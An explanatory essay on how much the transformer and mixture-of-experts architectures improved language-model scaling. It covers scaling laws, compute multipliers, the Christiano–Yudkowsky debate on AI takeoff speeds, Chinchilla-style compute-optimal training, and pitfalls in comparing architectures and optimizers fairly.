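# Were the transformer and mixture-of-experts scaling breakthroughs?

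## The architectures and the dispute over how much they mattered

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all language models are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions whose numerical settings, called parameters, come from training on large amounts of text. A network's architecture specifies what each part computes and which parts feed into which others.

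In the late 2010s, the transformer replaced the LSTM as the standard architecture for text. Developers later began to move from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. Many people call both changes breakthroughs, often meaning that the enormous training budgets of recent years would have achieved far less without them. Others consider them useful but moderate improvements. To judge between these views, one needs to know what the architectures do and in what units to measure an improvement.

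### Loss, compute and scaling laws

Language models are commonly compared by their loss, the average error in predicting the next token of text they did not see in training. The error at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If a model assigned the correct token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.25 at another, its errors are 0.69 and 1.39, and its loss over the two is 1.04. Lower is better, and a model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

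No model, however large, can reach zero loss on real text, because some of the text is unpredictable. After the words "the coin came up", even a perfect model has to split its probability evenly between "heads" and "tails", which gives it a loss of 0.69 at that position. The loss due to this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss. A better architecture or a bigger budget can shrink only the rest, which is called the reducible loss.

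Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. For a dense network, a rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. A toy model with a million parameters and ten million tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10^13 operations. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23. Older texts often give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, and GPT-3 took 3,640 of them.

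When researchers train a series of models on growing budgets and plot loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, the points tend to lie close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, and a power law fitted to training results is a scaling law. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay of 2020 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, uses one for the GPT-3 family of models:

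loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. With C at 3,640 the formula yields a loss of 1.73. The number 2.57 is the coefficient, which sets the height of the curve, and 0.048 is the exponent, which sets how fast the curve falls. It falls slowly. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.9, so a model with ten times GPT-3's budget should reach 1.55. To get to 0.86, roughly half of GPT-3's loss, Gwern calculated that one would need 2.2 million times the compute. The formula has no term for irreducible loss and would sink towards zero if one followed it far enough, so it can only hold over a limited range. Fuller versions add a constant for the floor and apply the power law to what lies above it.

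People argue about architectures in multiples of compute because these curves are so flat that a small drop in loss can take a large increase in compute. If a new design reached 1.55 on GPT-3's budget, down from 1.73, the loss would fall by only about a tenth, but the old design would need ten times the compute to match it. That ratio, ten, is the new design's compute multiplier.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

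LSTM stands for long short-term memory. It is a recurrent network: it reads text one token at a time, and it carries what it has gathered in a memory of fixed size, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. At each token the network computes three sets of gates, each gate being a number between 0 and 1. The forget gates multiply the old contents of the memory, the input gates set how much new material enters, and the output gates set how much of the memory reaches the prediction. In short:

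new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new material

To predict "are" rather than "is" in the sentence "The keys that the man left on the table are mine", the network must retain the fact that the subject is plural across the seven words from "that" to "table". If the forget gate for the number that stores this fact stays at 0.9, 48% of the signal survives those seven steps, and less than one part in thirty thousand would survive a hundred. Training can produce gates that stay at 1 and preserve the signal in full. But the memory does not grow with the text, so everything else worth keeping has to share the same space.

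Another drawback is that an LSTM has to process text in order, because its memory after each token depends on its memory after the previous one. The processors used to train large networks are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, and an LSTM leaves much of that capacity idle.

Attention lets the network take information directly from earlier positions in the text, without carrying it through the memory step by step. Each position produces a query, which is a short list of numbers, and every earlier position has a key, which is matched against the query, and a value, which holds its content. The network multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In the example, if the position just before "are" has a score of 3 with "keys", 1 with "man" and 0 with "table", and we ignore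 the other words, the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the average consists mostly of information from "keys".

Researchers first added attention to LSTMs, and this combination was already popular, especially in translation, when a team at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. The transformer keeps attention but removes the recurrence. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens draw on earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A large model stacks dozens of these layers. Because the whole training text is available from the start, the hardware can process all positions at once. However, the computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while an LSTM's grows only in proportion to it. A passage of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 pairs of a token and an earlier one, and a passage of 2,000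 tokens contains about two million.

It is unclear which of these differences mattered most. In a note to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern took papers relating transformers to recurrent networks as a hint that the transformer may have no inherently new capability, and that its advantage may be a lower-level one, such as how efficiently it trains on contemporary hardware. If so, a comparison that counts only arithmetic operations would miss part of the gain, because LSTMs tend to leave hardware idle, so each operation takes more time and money than in a transformer.

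### What a mixture-of-experts layer does

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is usually a transformer that replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with several, called experts, and adds a small network called the router. For each token, the router scores every expert. The token passes through the one or few experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores.

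Suppose a model has eight experts with a billion parameters each, counted over all its layers, and two billion parameters in its shared parts. If each token goes through two experts, the model has ten billion total parameters and four billion active ones. Training it takes about as many operations per token as training a dense model with four billion parameters, but it has the storage capacity of ten billion. Engineers hope this extra capacity lowers the loss with almost no extra arithmetic. The model still needs memory for all ten billion parameters, and the engineers have to keep the router from sending most of the text to a few experts.

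This makes parameter counts a poor guide for comparing the two kinds of model. In 2020 Gwern dismissed the counts of early MoE systems, such as Google's GShard, arguing that the additional parameters "do little" and that such a model resembled a few hundred shallow ones glued together. That was an early opinion about these models and did not address loss at equal compute, but the warning about counting parameters still applies.

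The two changes also have different baselines. The transformer's gain is measured against the LSTM. MoE is added to a transformer, so its gain can be measured only against a dense transformer.

### The exchange of September 2021

The argument over how much all this mattered grew out of a larger one about how suddenly AI might transform the world. In his essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued that the transformation would probably be gradual, meaning that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a far more abrupt change was likely. The two discussed the essay on September 14, 2021, as Yudkowsky commented on it live, and continued later that month in written chats that colleagues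 joined. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson, in a debate with Yudkowsky, compared the coming of AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention helped lead to others over decades.

Both men believed that their view fitted the history of machine learning, and both were frustrated by how hard it was to find a prediction on which they differed. Christiano said he would count it as evidence for Yudkowsky if adding more layers to a network stopped helping and a clever idea then made something remarkable happen. He mostly ruled out AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because it had plugged neural networks into existing Go algorithms in almost the most straightforward way. He would also reject the step from LSTM to transformer, or MoE, because "the quantitative effect size isn't that big". But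 he would be surprised if an idea of this sort turned an algorithm that was not scaling into one that was. He added that the jump needed to surprise him was shrinking, and that in a few years even a clever innovation worth a factor of four in compute would be very surprising.

Yudkowsky suggested that transformers would have exceeded the factor of four in the year they came out. Christiano first guessed that they would not have, but changed his mind after looking at the translation results in the original paper, which he read as a saving of ten to a hundred times. A commenter who rechecked the numbers found little support for that reading. Christiano acknowledged that gains of that size counted against his view, but he considered them one data point among many and did not expect gains as large to keep coming. Yudkowsky did expect them to, which gave the two a fairly sharp disagreement after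 days of looking for one.

Christiano reasoned that when few people work on a problem and little money is at stake, a small team may find something that beats everyone else by a wide margin. As more people and money enter the field, researchers make the easy large gains, and the remaining gains are smaller. He named AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and the transformer as big wins by groups that were small relative to their fields. He judged the transformer's win to be much the smaller of the two, which fitted the decline he expected. He said it would be a significant strike against his position if DeepMind beat its sister laboratory Google Brain at translation by a factor of ten in compute within the next year.

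Yudkowsky thought that a technique improves with more compute up to a point, after which somebody has to find a new technique before more compute helps. He guessed that the best systems from before the transformer, if scaled to the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would have failed outright or levelled off. He also allowed that an idea might look only slightly better when first demonstrated and be worth four or ten times the compute a couple of years later, once others had worked out the details. He did not believe that stacking more layers would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. He expected AGI to take at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four.

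Christiano responded to the point about saturation by arguing that almost anything developed at one scale works badly far beyond it, because nobody has adjusted it for the larger scale. He said people usually find the many small techniques a method needs as they scale it up. An old method that fails when scaled up unchanged may therefore have failed because nobody made these adjustments. This objection is reasonable and weakens the evidence that LSTMs were exhausted, but it doesn't show that adjustments would have made them work at larger scales.

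Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed even about how to count the ideas. Yudkowsky saw one big insight, that deep networks could train without their internal signals exploding or dying out. Christiano saw many smaller contributions from different places, including attention, and said the transformer's history was much like taking the LSTM out of an LSTM with attention. When asked whether the transformer was itself a big insight, Yudkowsky said it was hard to judge.

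In the comments under the published transcript, Gwern made the most direct challenge to Christiano's remark, asking why the step from LSTM to transformer should not count. Gwern wrote that hardly anyone had seen an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters because LSTMs floundered past that size. As evidence, Gwern cited a graph from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in which the performance gap between the two architectures widens as they grow, and a speech-recognition study in which the transformer's lead widened with compute. On this reading, the transformer had done what Christiano said would surprise him, and the field would have plateaued without it. Yudkowsky added that this had roughly been his impression too.

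Christiano called transformers a big deal but did not accept the story about the plateau, which depends on what other researchers would have done instead. His main reply was that if existing methods flounder at about the scale at which people already work, a replacement that continues to improve gives its discoverers a lead but no sudden leap, because nobody has much more compute in reserve. He agreed that takeoff would be abrupt if existing methods floundered at 10^25 operations while researchers had budgets of 10^30, and a new idea then brought a speedup of more than ten times, but he did not think the transformer was such a case. He also considered an abrupt takeoff in which a modest improvement leads to very rapid growth in spending. This somewhat resembled recent history, but he doubted that it would recur near the end, when most of the feasible growth would already have happened.

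The dispute mattered for forecasts. If progress comes mainly from larger budgets and many small improvements, recent trends are a fair guide to the next few years, and no single group is likely to pull far ahead through one idea. If it comes in jumps, progress may rise above those trends with little warning. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the chats, argued that an AI-driven acceleration of research is plausible by default, but that a huge algorithmic leap of a historically very rare kind at just the same time would be a separate miracle, so forecasters should give a scenario that requires both a much lower probability. Yudkowsky saw little value in such base rates. He said that the first powered aeroplane flew when earlier machines had not, and that nobody could have predicted this by studying trends in transport. The two sides differed only in degree, however, as Christiano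 himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at around 30%.

### Four tests for a scaling breakthrough

Christiano and Gwern could look at the same pair of architectures and disagree partly because they were asking about different properties. The exchange contains four questions, which are easier to answer one at a time:

1. Size: how large is the compute multiplier at a stated amount of training compute?
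2. Growth: does the multiplier increase as compute increases?
3. Stalling: does the old method stop improving, so that more compute no longer lowers its loss?
4. Pace: how large is the gain beside what the field usually achieves in the same time?

The measured benefit of an architecture can depend heavily on the scale at which it is tested. If an architecture's compute multiplier is 1.5 at 10^18 operations and doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute, it will be 3 at 10^20, 6 at 10^22 and 12 at 10^24. A team that tests it on small models in the year of its invention will report a modest improvement, well under Christiano's factor of four, while a team that tests it near the scale of GPT-3 will find a factor of about ten. Both results will be correct. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a more recent assessment, describes the transformer's lead over the LSTM as growing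 with scale in this way, and estimates that the other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 together account for perhaps a factor of ten.

A growing multiplier is easy to confuse with stalling. If the old method's loss keeps falling, however slowly, and does not level off above the new method's loss, some finite amount of compute will let it match the new method. The multiplier is then a definite number, though perhaps an extremely high one. If the old method levels off at a loss of 3.0 and the new one reaches 2.8, no amount of compute will close the gap, so there is no multiplier. Christiano said that stalling in this strict sense would surprise him. His reply to Gwern adds a condition about how far the stalling point lies below the budgets researchers can already afford, which matters for the forecasts but not for the test itself.

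How much a gain matters depends on how fast the field is already improving. A fourfold gain is two years of progress in a field that doubles its efficiency every year, but only six months in one that improves sixteenfold a year. Christiano also counted effort. By an innovation he meant a gain that took little work to find compared with all the work that had already gone into the problem, so a large gain would trouble him less if it came from a large team than if it came from ten people.

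A few invented cases show that one change can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the first three, the field ordinarily cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of three each year.

| Invented change | Size | Growth | Stalling | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a factor of 3 at every scale | 3, below Christiano's bar | No | No | One ordinary year |
| Multiplier rises from 1.5 at 10^18 operations to 12 at 10^24 | Below the bar at first, far above it later | Yes | No | Under half a year at the small scale, about two years at the large one |
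| Equal to the old method up to 10^20 operations, where the old method levels off | 1 up to that point, no finite value well beyond it | Yes | Yes | Nothing at first, then beyond comparison |
| Saves a factor of 10 at every scale, in a neglected field that gains a factor of 10 a year | 10, well above the bar | No | No | One ordinary year |

Anyone who tested the change in the third row at 10^19 operations would overlook it, and it best fits the phrase "scaling breakthrough". The number in the last row, by contrast, is impressive, but nothing unusual produced it.

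Christiano's remark is mainly about the size of the effect and secondarily about pace. Gwern's objection is about growth and stalling, so both could be correct if the gain was small at the scale Christiano had in mind. The objection also covers only the LSTM and the transformer. Answering Christiano's other claim, that the effect of MoE was not big enough either, requires a separate comparison against a different baseline.

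## From a difference in loss to a multiple of compute

Two of the four tests, size and growth, depend on the compute multiplier. Researchers usually estimate it indirectly. They train models of each architecture at several compute budgets, fit a curve to each architecture's losses, and use the curves to work out how much compute each architecture needs to reach the same loss.

### The scaling law and the compute multiplier

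The usual curve is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−g)

where L(C) is the lowest loss that an architecture can reach with C operations of training compute, E is the irreducible loss, A is the coefficient and g is the exponent. The last term, A × C^(−g), is the reducible loss. Models with the same budget can end up with quite different losses, because they differ in size, amount of text and training settings. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) deals with this by keeping only the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitting the curve to those points. If the poorer runs stayed in, bad settings could pass for a bad architecture.

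To find the compute needed for a given loss, one solves the equation for C:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/g)

Because g is small, reaching a low loss takes a lot of compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives from this equation that halving the reducible loss multiplies the required compute by 2^(1/g), which is about a thousand if g is 0.10 and about a million if g is 0.05.

The compute multiplier is the compute the old architecture needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new one needs to reach the same loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) compares architectures this way.

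The other common name, compute-equivalent gain, comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted a common unit for improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Their definition has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
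2. Measure the performance of a model with the improvement and the same compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the improvement would perform as well as the improved one.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The models have to be compute-optimal, or part of the measured gain will come from fixing a badly planned baseline. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on several tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. They calculated each gain at a single scale and did not estimate how it would change with scale.

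Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extended the definition of the multiplier from a number to a function of compute. If f(C) is the multiplier, the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. f(C) is undefined where one of the methods stops improving. Their C is the old method's compute, while the C of Davidson and colleagues is the new method's. The two conventions differ only when the multiplier varies. The formulas below use the old method's compute unless otherwise noted.

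### When the exponents are equal

Suppose that both architectures have the same exponent g. They also share E if they train on the same text, since the unpredictability belongs to the text. Dividing one compute requirement by the other cancels the loss and leaves

multiplier = (A_old / A_new)^(1/g)

This is a constant shift, so the two architectures form parallel lines on a plot of reducible loss against compute with both axes logarithmic. In a newsletter post, the research institute Epoch AI describes such an improvement as moving the whole curve to the left, and notes that researchers often multiply the gain by the actual compute to get "effective compute". With a multiplier of 3, the new architecture reaches the same loss with 10^23 operations as the old one does with 3 × 10^23.

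Suppose that E is 1.9 and that, on the same budget, the old architecture reaches a loss of 2.90 and the new one reaches 2.85. The total loss is less than 2% lower, but the reducible loss is 5% lower, having dropped from 1.00 to 0.95. If g is 0.10, the compute multiplier is (1/0.95)^10, or about 1.67. If g is 0.05, it is (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8. The same gap in loss therefore corresponds to a larger multiple of compute when the curves are flatter. To reach Christiano's factor of four, a new architecture would have to cut the reducible loss by 13% if g is 0.10, but by only 7% if g is 0.05.

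The large power 1/g also magnifies errors. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the source of the graph that Gwern cited, estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. With a reducible loss of 1.00, a difference of 0.02 corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.2 if g is 0.10 and 1.5 if g is 0.05. A claimed gain of that size from one pair of runs may therefore be due to chance.

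The gap in loss can also shrink while the compute multiplier stays constant. In the example, the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.025 by the time the old architecture's reducible loss has fallen to 0.50, because the new architecture's reducible loss is always 5% lower. The compute saving is the same as before, though someone who saw the two loss curves converge might conclude that the advantage disappears at scale. If the gap had stayed at 0.05, it would have been 10% of the old architecture's reducible loss, and the multiplier would have risen from 1.67 to about 2.9.

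### When the exponents differ

With different exponents, the same division gives

multiplier = (A_old / A_new)^(1/g_new) × C^(1 − g_old/g_new)

The first factor is fixed and the second depends on scale. In a hypothetical example, the old architecture has an exponent of 0.080 and the new one has an exponent of 0.093. The power of C is then 1 − 0.080/0.093, or about 0.14, so the multiplier grows about 6.9-fold for every million-fold rise in compute. If it starts at 2, it will be about 14 after one million-fold rise and about 95 after a second.

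The same two curves give a different growth rate if we measure scale by the new architecture's compute. The power becomes 0.093/0.080 − 1, or about 0.16, so the multiplier grows about 9.4-fold per million-fold rise in that compute. The old architecture's compute must rise about 9.4-million-fold over the same range to match the new one's loss. Both growth rates are correct, but comparing rates from different papers requires knowing which architecture's compute each paper uses to measure scale.

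A better exponent does not guarantee a lower loss at any particular budget. If the old coefficient is 30 and the new one is 50, the new architecture has the higher loss at small budgets. The curves cross where C^(0.093 − 0.080) = 50/30, at about 1.2 × 10^17 operations.

| Compute | Reducible loss, old | Reducible loss, new | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 0.51 |
| 10^17 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
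| 10^19 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| 10^21 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| 10^23 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 6.8 |

A team that compared the two at 10^15 operations would find that the new architecture needed about twice as much compute as the old one, and might well abandon the new one. The multiplier passes Christiano's factor of four only at about 2 × 10^21 operations. The old architecture's loss keeps falling throughout the table.

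Crossing points are hard to estimate precisely when the exponents are close. If the new coefficient were 51 rather than 50, a change of 2%, the curves would cross at about 5 × 10^17, nearly five times as much compute. The coefficients also have little meaning in this form, because A is the reducible loss that the curve implies for a single operation of training. Chen and colleagues instead divide C by a reference budget, which makes A the reducible loss at that budget. With a reference of 10^19, the coefficients 30 and 50 become 0.91 and 0.86, so the new architecture has the lower reducible loss at that scale.

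### From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's

The multiplier can also change with scale when the architecture stays the same. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more training text, and a rule for doing so that works at small budgets may be a poor one for large budgets.

To study the choice, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They described the losses with

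L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is again the irreducible loss. The term with N is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss due to limited training. Their fit gave E = 1.69, a = 406.4, α = 0.34, b = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer who doubles the model on the same budget has to halve the text, which lowers the parameter term and raises the data term. The best split is the one at which a further shift in either direction would raise one term by more than it lowered the other.

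Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, with model size N growing as C^0.73 and training data D as C^0.27. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, which for the same increase in compute means a factor of roughly 3.2 each. Later work traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters in small models.

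Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested the new rule against the company's own model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. According to the fitted formula, Gopher's reducible loss is 0.30 and Chinchilla's is 0.25. The formula also implies that the best split between parameters and tokens would have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute, a multiplier of about four.

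Gundlach and colleagues worked out how this gain depends on scale. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as true, imagined a developer who follows Kaplan's rule, and asked how much compute the best split would need to reach the same loss. Their answer is

multiplier = 1.85 × 10^(−20) × C × (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

The expression in brackets is the developer's reducible loss, with the parameter term first and the data term second. The table below gives the split under each rule and the resulting multiplier.

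| Compute | Kaplan's rule | Best split by the formula | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million parameters, 960 million tokens | 10 million parameters, 170 million tokens | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 650 million parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 |
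| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4.0 trillion tokens | 18 |

The two rules nearly agree at 10^19 operations, and for somewhat larger budgets their disagreement wastes little compute. At 10^20, Kaplan's rule leads to a model 2.2 times too large but wastes only about a fifth of the compute, because near the best split an increase in one term of the loss almost cancels the decrease in the other. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size need at most 20% more compute. At 10^24, the model is nearly thirty times too large. Its parameter term has almost vanished while its data term remains high, so making the model even larger would barely help. For budgets well below 10^19, the rule makes models too small.

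Gundlach and colleagues class this as a scale-dependent gain without an exponent change. That is accurate for α and β, which are the same under both rules, and over the range of the table the reducible loss under Kaplan's rule doesn't follow a power law in compute. At far larger budgets, however, only the data term would matter under Kaplan's rule, and the reducible loss would fall as C^(−0.076) rather than C^(−0.154). Someone comparing loss with compute alone then couldn't tell bad proportions of parameters and data from a worse exponent.

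The size of the gain depends on the fitted constants. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists a second set, from a re-analysis in which Besiroglu and colleagues claim to correct minor errors in the original fit. With those constants, the multiplier falls from 3.4 to about 2.2 at 10^22 operations and from 18 to about 8 at 10^24, so it still grows with scale, but less steeply. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that for many historical models nobody knows which rule the developers followed, so these figures compare the two rules and may overstate what the field gained by switching.

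The corrected constants fit the popular version of Chinchilla's rule, about 20 tokens per parameter, better than the original ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((α − β)/(α + β)), so it stays almost constant when α and β are almost equal, as in the corrected fit. With the original constants, the ratio rises from about 30 at 10^19 operations to about 100 at 10^24. In either case, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one for much longer because it is cheaper to run.

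### Separate exponents for parameters, data and compute

A claim that an architecture has a better exponent should specify which exponent, because there are several. Kaplan and colleagues measured three for the transformer: 0.076 for parameters, with ample text; 0.095 for data, with large models; and 0.050 for compute, with the best split between model size and data. They fitted all three to the total loss, so they are not comparable with the exponents above.

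In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the compute exponent follows from the other two. At the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α + β)), so the parameter term a/N^α falls as C to the power −αβ/(α + β). The data term falls at the same rate, and therefore

g = αβ / (α + β)

*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to comparing architectures in particle physics, uses this result to get the compute curve from a fit of N and D. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, g is about 0.154. It is always smaller than both α and β because the compute budget is split between parameters and text.

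Suppose that two architectures share a β of 0.28, but the old one has an α of 0.25 and the new one an α of 0.34. The new architecture therefore makes better use of additional parameters, while both improve equally fast with additional text. A researcher who trains very large models of both kinds on increasing amounts of text will find parallel lines and correctly report that the architecture does not affect the exponent. Another researcher, who trains ever larger models on ample text, will find diverging lines and report, also correctly, that the architecture does affect the exponent. The compute exponents are 0.132 and 0.154, and the compute multiplier grows about 6.9-fold per million-fold rise in compute, as in the earlier example.

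Two architectures can also have different values of α and β but the same compute exponent. For example, an architecture with α and β both at 0.30 has a compute exponent of 0.15, as does one with an α of 0.25 and a β of 0.375. Their coefficients can then give one of them the same lead in compute at every scale, even though each needs a different balance of parameters and text to achieve its best loss.

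The LSTM graph that Gwern cited in reply to Christiano has parameters on its horizontal axis. A widening gap between the LSTM and transformer curves suggests that the transformer uses additional parameters better, but converting that gap into a compute multiplier also requires knowing how much text and computation each model used.

### How the assumed irreducible loss moves the exponent

Researchers can't measure E directly, so they estimate it by extrapolating their curves to unlimited compute. E can be no higher than the lowest loss any model has reached. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates E at 0.593 bits per byte of text and gives an upper limit of 0.638, the loss of the model Kimi-K2-Base. The true value could be anywhere below that limit, and the value researchers choose affects the exponent.

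The fitted exponent depends on the value assumed for E. Suppose an architecture has a loss of 3.4 with a compute budget C and 3.0 with 100 times as much. If E is 1.9, the reducible loss falls from 1.5 to 1.1, which gives an exponent of about 0.067. If E is 1.5, it falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the exponent is about 0.051. Leaving E out gives an exponent of 0.027.

This explains much of the scatter in published exponents. The formula for the GPT-3 models had an exponent of 0.048 and no E. Kaplan and colleagues also left out E, though they noted that their trends must eventually level off. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), such values seem to conflict with Chinchilla's 0.15 because Chinchilla's exponent applies only to the reducible loss. Pearce and Song recommend including E in every fit of loss against compute. *On the origin of neural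 scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out E for the Pythia models, a public series of transformers, changed the exponent for parameters by nearly a factor of two and made the fit far worse.

A comparison of two architectures has to use the same E for both. An error in E then has little effect on the multiplier within the range of the measurements, but more beyond it. Suppose the old architecture has the losses above, 3.4 and 3.0, and the new one reaches 3.2 and 2.75 on the same budgets. At the larger budget, the multiplier is about 16 if E is 1.9 and 15 if E is 1.5. At a budget a million times larger still, it is about 680 if E is 1.9 and 370 if E is 1.5. Gundlach and colleagues, who used 1.9, repeated their fits with values from 1.6 to 2.2 and found relatively little effect on their exponents. Their totals depended much more on the gap between the two architectures' exponents.

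## How to compare two architectures fairly

The formulas for the compute multiplier take both loss curves as given. But every point on those curves comes from a training run, and small mistakes in setting up the runs can distort the multiplier, just as chance differences between runs can. Someone who sets up the new architecture slightly better than the old one can easily produce an apparent gain by accident.

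Much of the evidence about such mistakes comes from research on optimizers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes to its parameters. A new optimizer, like a new architecture, is supposed to reach the same loss with less compute, and researchers have retested claims that one does many times.

### The baseline and the shared conditions

The first step is to find the strongest version of the old method. Otherwise the new method gets credit for improvements that the old one could also have had. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that various new optimizers were up to twice as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW. At least five papers had used an AdamW baseline with a learning rate taken from the GPT-3 recipe. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters.) Changing only the learning rate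 made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. None of the ten alternatives was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

This problem had come up before. The developers of LAMB, an optimizer designed for very large batches of text, had claimed that it outperformed Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, in training Google's BERT model with them. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam and reached a loss of 1.277 at one of these batch sizes, against 1.342 for LAMB.

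The right baseline for comparing architectures also depends on the question. If the question is what the field gained in 2017, the baseline should be the best LSTM that researchers could have built at the time. Measuring how much recurrence itself hurts performance requires an LSTM with every later improvement that works for both architectures.

Both architectures should train on the same text, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same context length (the amount of text the model can see at once). Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that produces longer tokens usually raises it. If the tokenizers differ but both models predict the same text, their losses can be compared per byte. For example, a model with a loss of 3.0 per token and tokens that average 4.0 bytes has a loss of 0.75 per byte. A model with a loss of 3.2 per token and tokens that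 average 4.5 bytes has a lower loss per byte, 0.71, despite its higher loss per token.

No conversion makes compute exponents comparable across different tokenizers and text. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their transformer, while Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.154 for theirs, using a different tokenizer and different text. An LSTM exponent from one paper and a transformer exponent from another therefore can't show that one architecture scales better.

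Even the order of the training text can affect a comparison. Wen and colleagues found that the code for the original tests of the Sophia optimizer didn't fully shuffle the text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is on shuffled text. In their own set-up, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models below 500 million parameters.

The choice of context length can favour either architecture. A very short context hides the transformer's ability to use distant text, while a very long one makes its attention require a lot of computation. A comparison should use a length that matters in practice, and its result may not hold at other lengths.

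### Tuning each architecture at every size

Each architecture should have its own training settings, because shared settings favour whichever one they happen to suit. When Chen and colleagues trained a modified transformer with the settings of a standard one, its loss at one size rose by 0.0078 and its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Wen and colleagues found a similar difference between optimizers. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

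Wen and colleagues tuned by changing one setting at a time, keeping a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until nothing helped. This takes a lot of compute. In Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, the search for good settings took 2.0 × 10^20 operations, more than the 1.5 × 10^20 needed for one full set of scaling runs with a constant learning rate.

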